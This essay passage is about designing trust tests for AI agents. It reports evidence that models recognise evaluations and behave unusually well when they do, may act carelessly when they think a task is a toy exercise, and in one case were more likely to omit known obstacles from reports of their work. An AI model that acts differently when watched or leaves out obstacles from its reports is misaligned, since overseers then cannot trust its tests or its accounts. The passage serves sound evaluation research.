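Natural material also has the advantage of looking less like a test. An agent that suspects a planted error may check more than it would in ordinary use. Suppose an agent checks 90% of the time when it suspects a test and 30% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in half of test runs but in only 1% of ordinary tasks, its checking rate will be 60% in testing and about 31% in ordinary use.

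Anthropic found a related effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model commented on being tested, or refused to answer for that reason, about 13% of the time, and generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to that recognition, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. The model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests accounted for only part of its improvement.

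Comments that a task may be a test are more common in the output of newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such comments in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because it had only three days to test the model.

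Suspecting a test can also make an agent more careless. OpenAI warns that a model may behave badly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment. An agent that decides a web page is part of an exercise might repeat the page's false figure because it thinks nobody will use the answer. Testers therefore can't correct a trust score by assuming that an agent always looks better when it suspects a test.

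More realistic tests make models less likely to suspect a test, but don't remove the problem. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools' replies. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed awareness. The suspicion that models expressed therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but a model may also suspect a test without writing it down.

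The same comparison would be useful in a trust test, but if an absurd figure makes an agent suspect a test, removing the suspicious runs also removes those in which the agent noticed the error. The tester should therefore vary the signs of a test, such as invented company names or a conveniently placed answer, independently of the planted claim. Clean controls with the same signs would show whether the agent checks more because something is wrong or because the set-up looks artificial.

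These checks need repeating for each new model, because a model that seldom hides a broken tool can have a successor that does so more often. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's November system card as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Both GPT-6.2 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

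### One trait or many habits

These scores may reflect a general tendency to be credulous or cautious. Some models behave consistently across conditions. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, the two Qwen 3.5 models objected to false statements in ordinary requests about as readily as when asked to verify them directly, and did so across languages. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 resisted changing its answers whether the pressure came from a user or a credible source. If such traits are common, a short test could predict much of what an agent will do elsewhere.

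The other view is that each score reflects a separate habit that the model learned for one kind of source or task. The rank correlations between Yang and colleagues' tool tests ranged from 0.67 to about zero, and the models Wu and colleagues tested lost most of their measured sensitivity to motives when the material changed. Song, Park and colleagues' label swaps add to this evidence, and the table shows how many percentage points more often five of the models selected a result when it carried a preferred label instead of an avoided one.

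| Model | Products | Accommodation | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 19.2 | 24.1 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.8 | 2.5 | 16.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |

GPT-5.4-nano was the least affected of the 12 models when choosing products and the most affected when choosing accommodation. Across the 12, the rank correlations calculated from the published figures are −0.43 between products and accommodation, 0.33 between products and papers, and 0.26 between accommodation and papers. These correlations are imprecise because there are so few models, and the strength of the swap varied because the labels differed between models and areas. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that some models are generally much more swayed by names than others.

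The evidence so far fits separate habits better, with perhaps a modest general tendency underneath. A general tendency would also have practical value only if testers could measure it well enough to predict new cases. If the average correlation between settings is *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates how closely average scores from two different sets of *k* settings would agree:

agreement = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

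The three correlations between Yang and colleagues' tools average 0.29. If new settings are as closely related as those three, which is uncertain, average scores from two sets of three settings would correlate at only about 0.55, and each set would need about ten settings to reach 0.8. A tester with fewer settings can still establish a narrower disposition, such as a preference for one booking site that persists through changes of wording, position and date.
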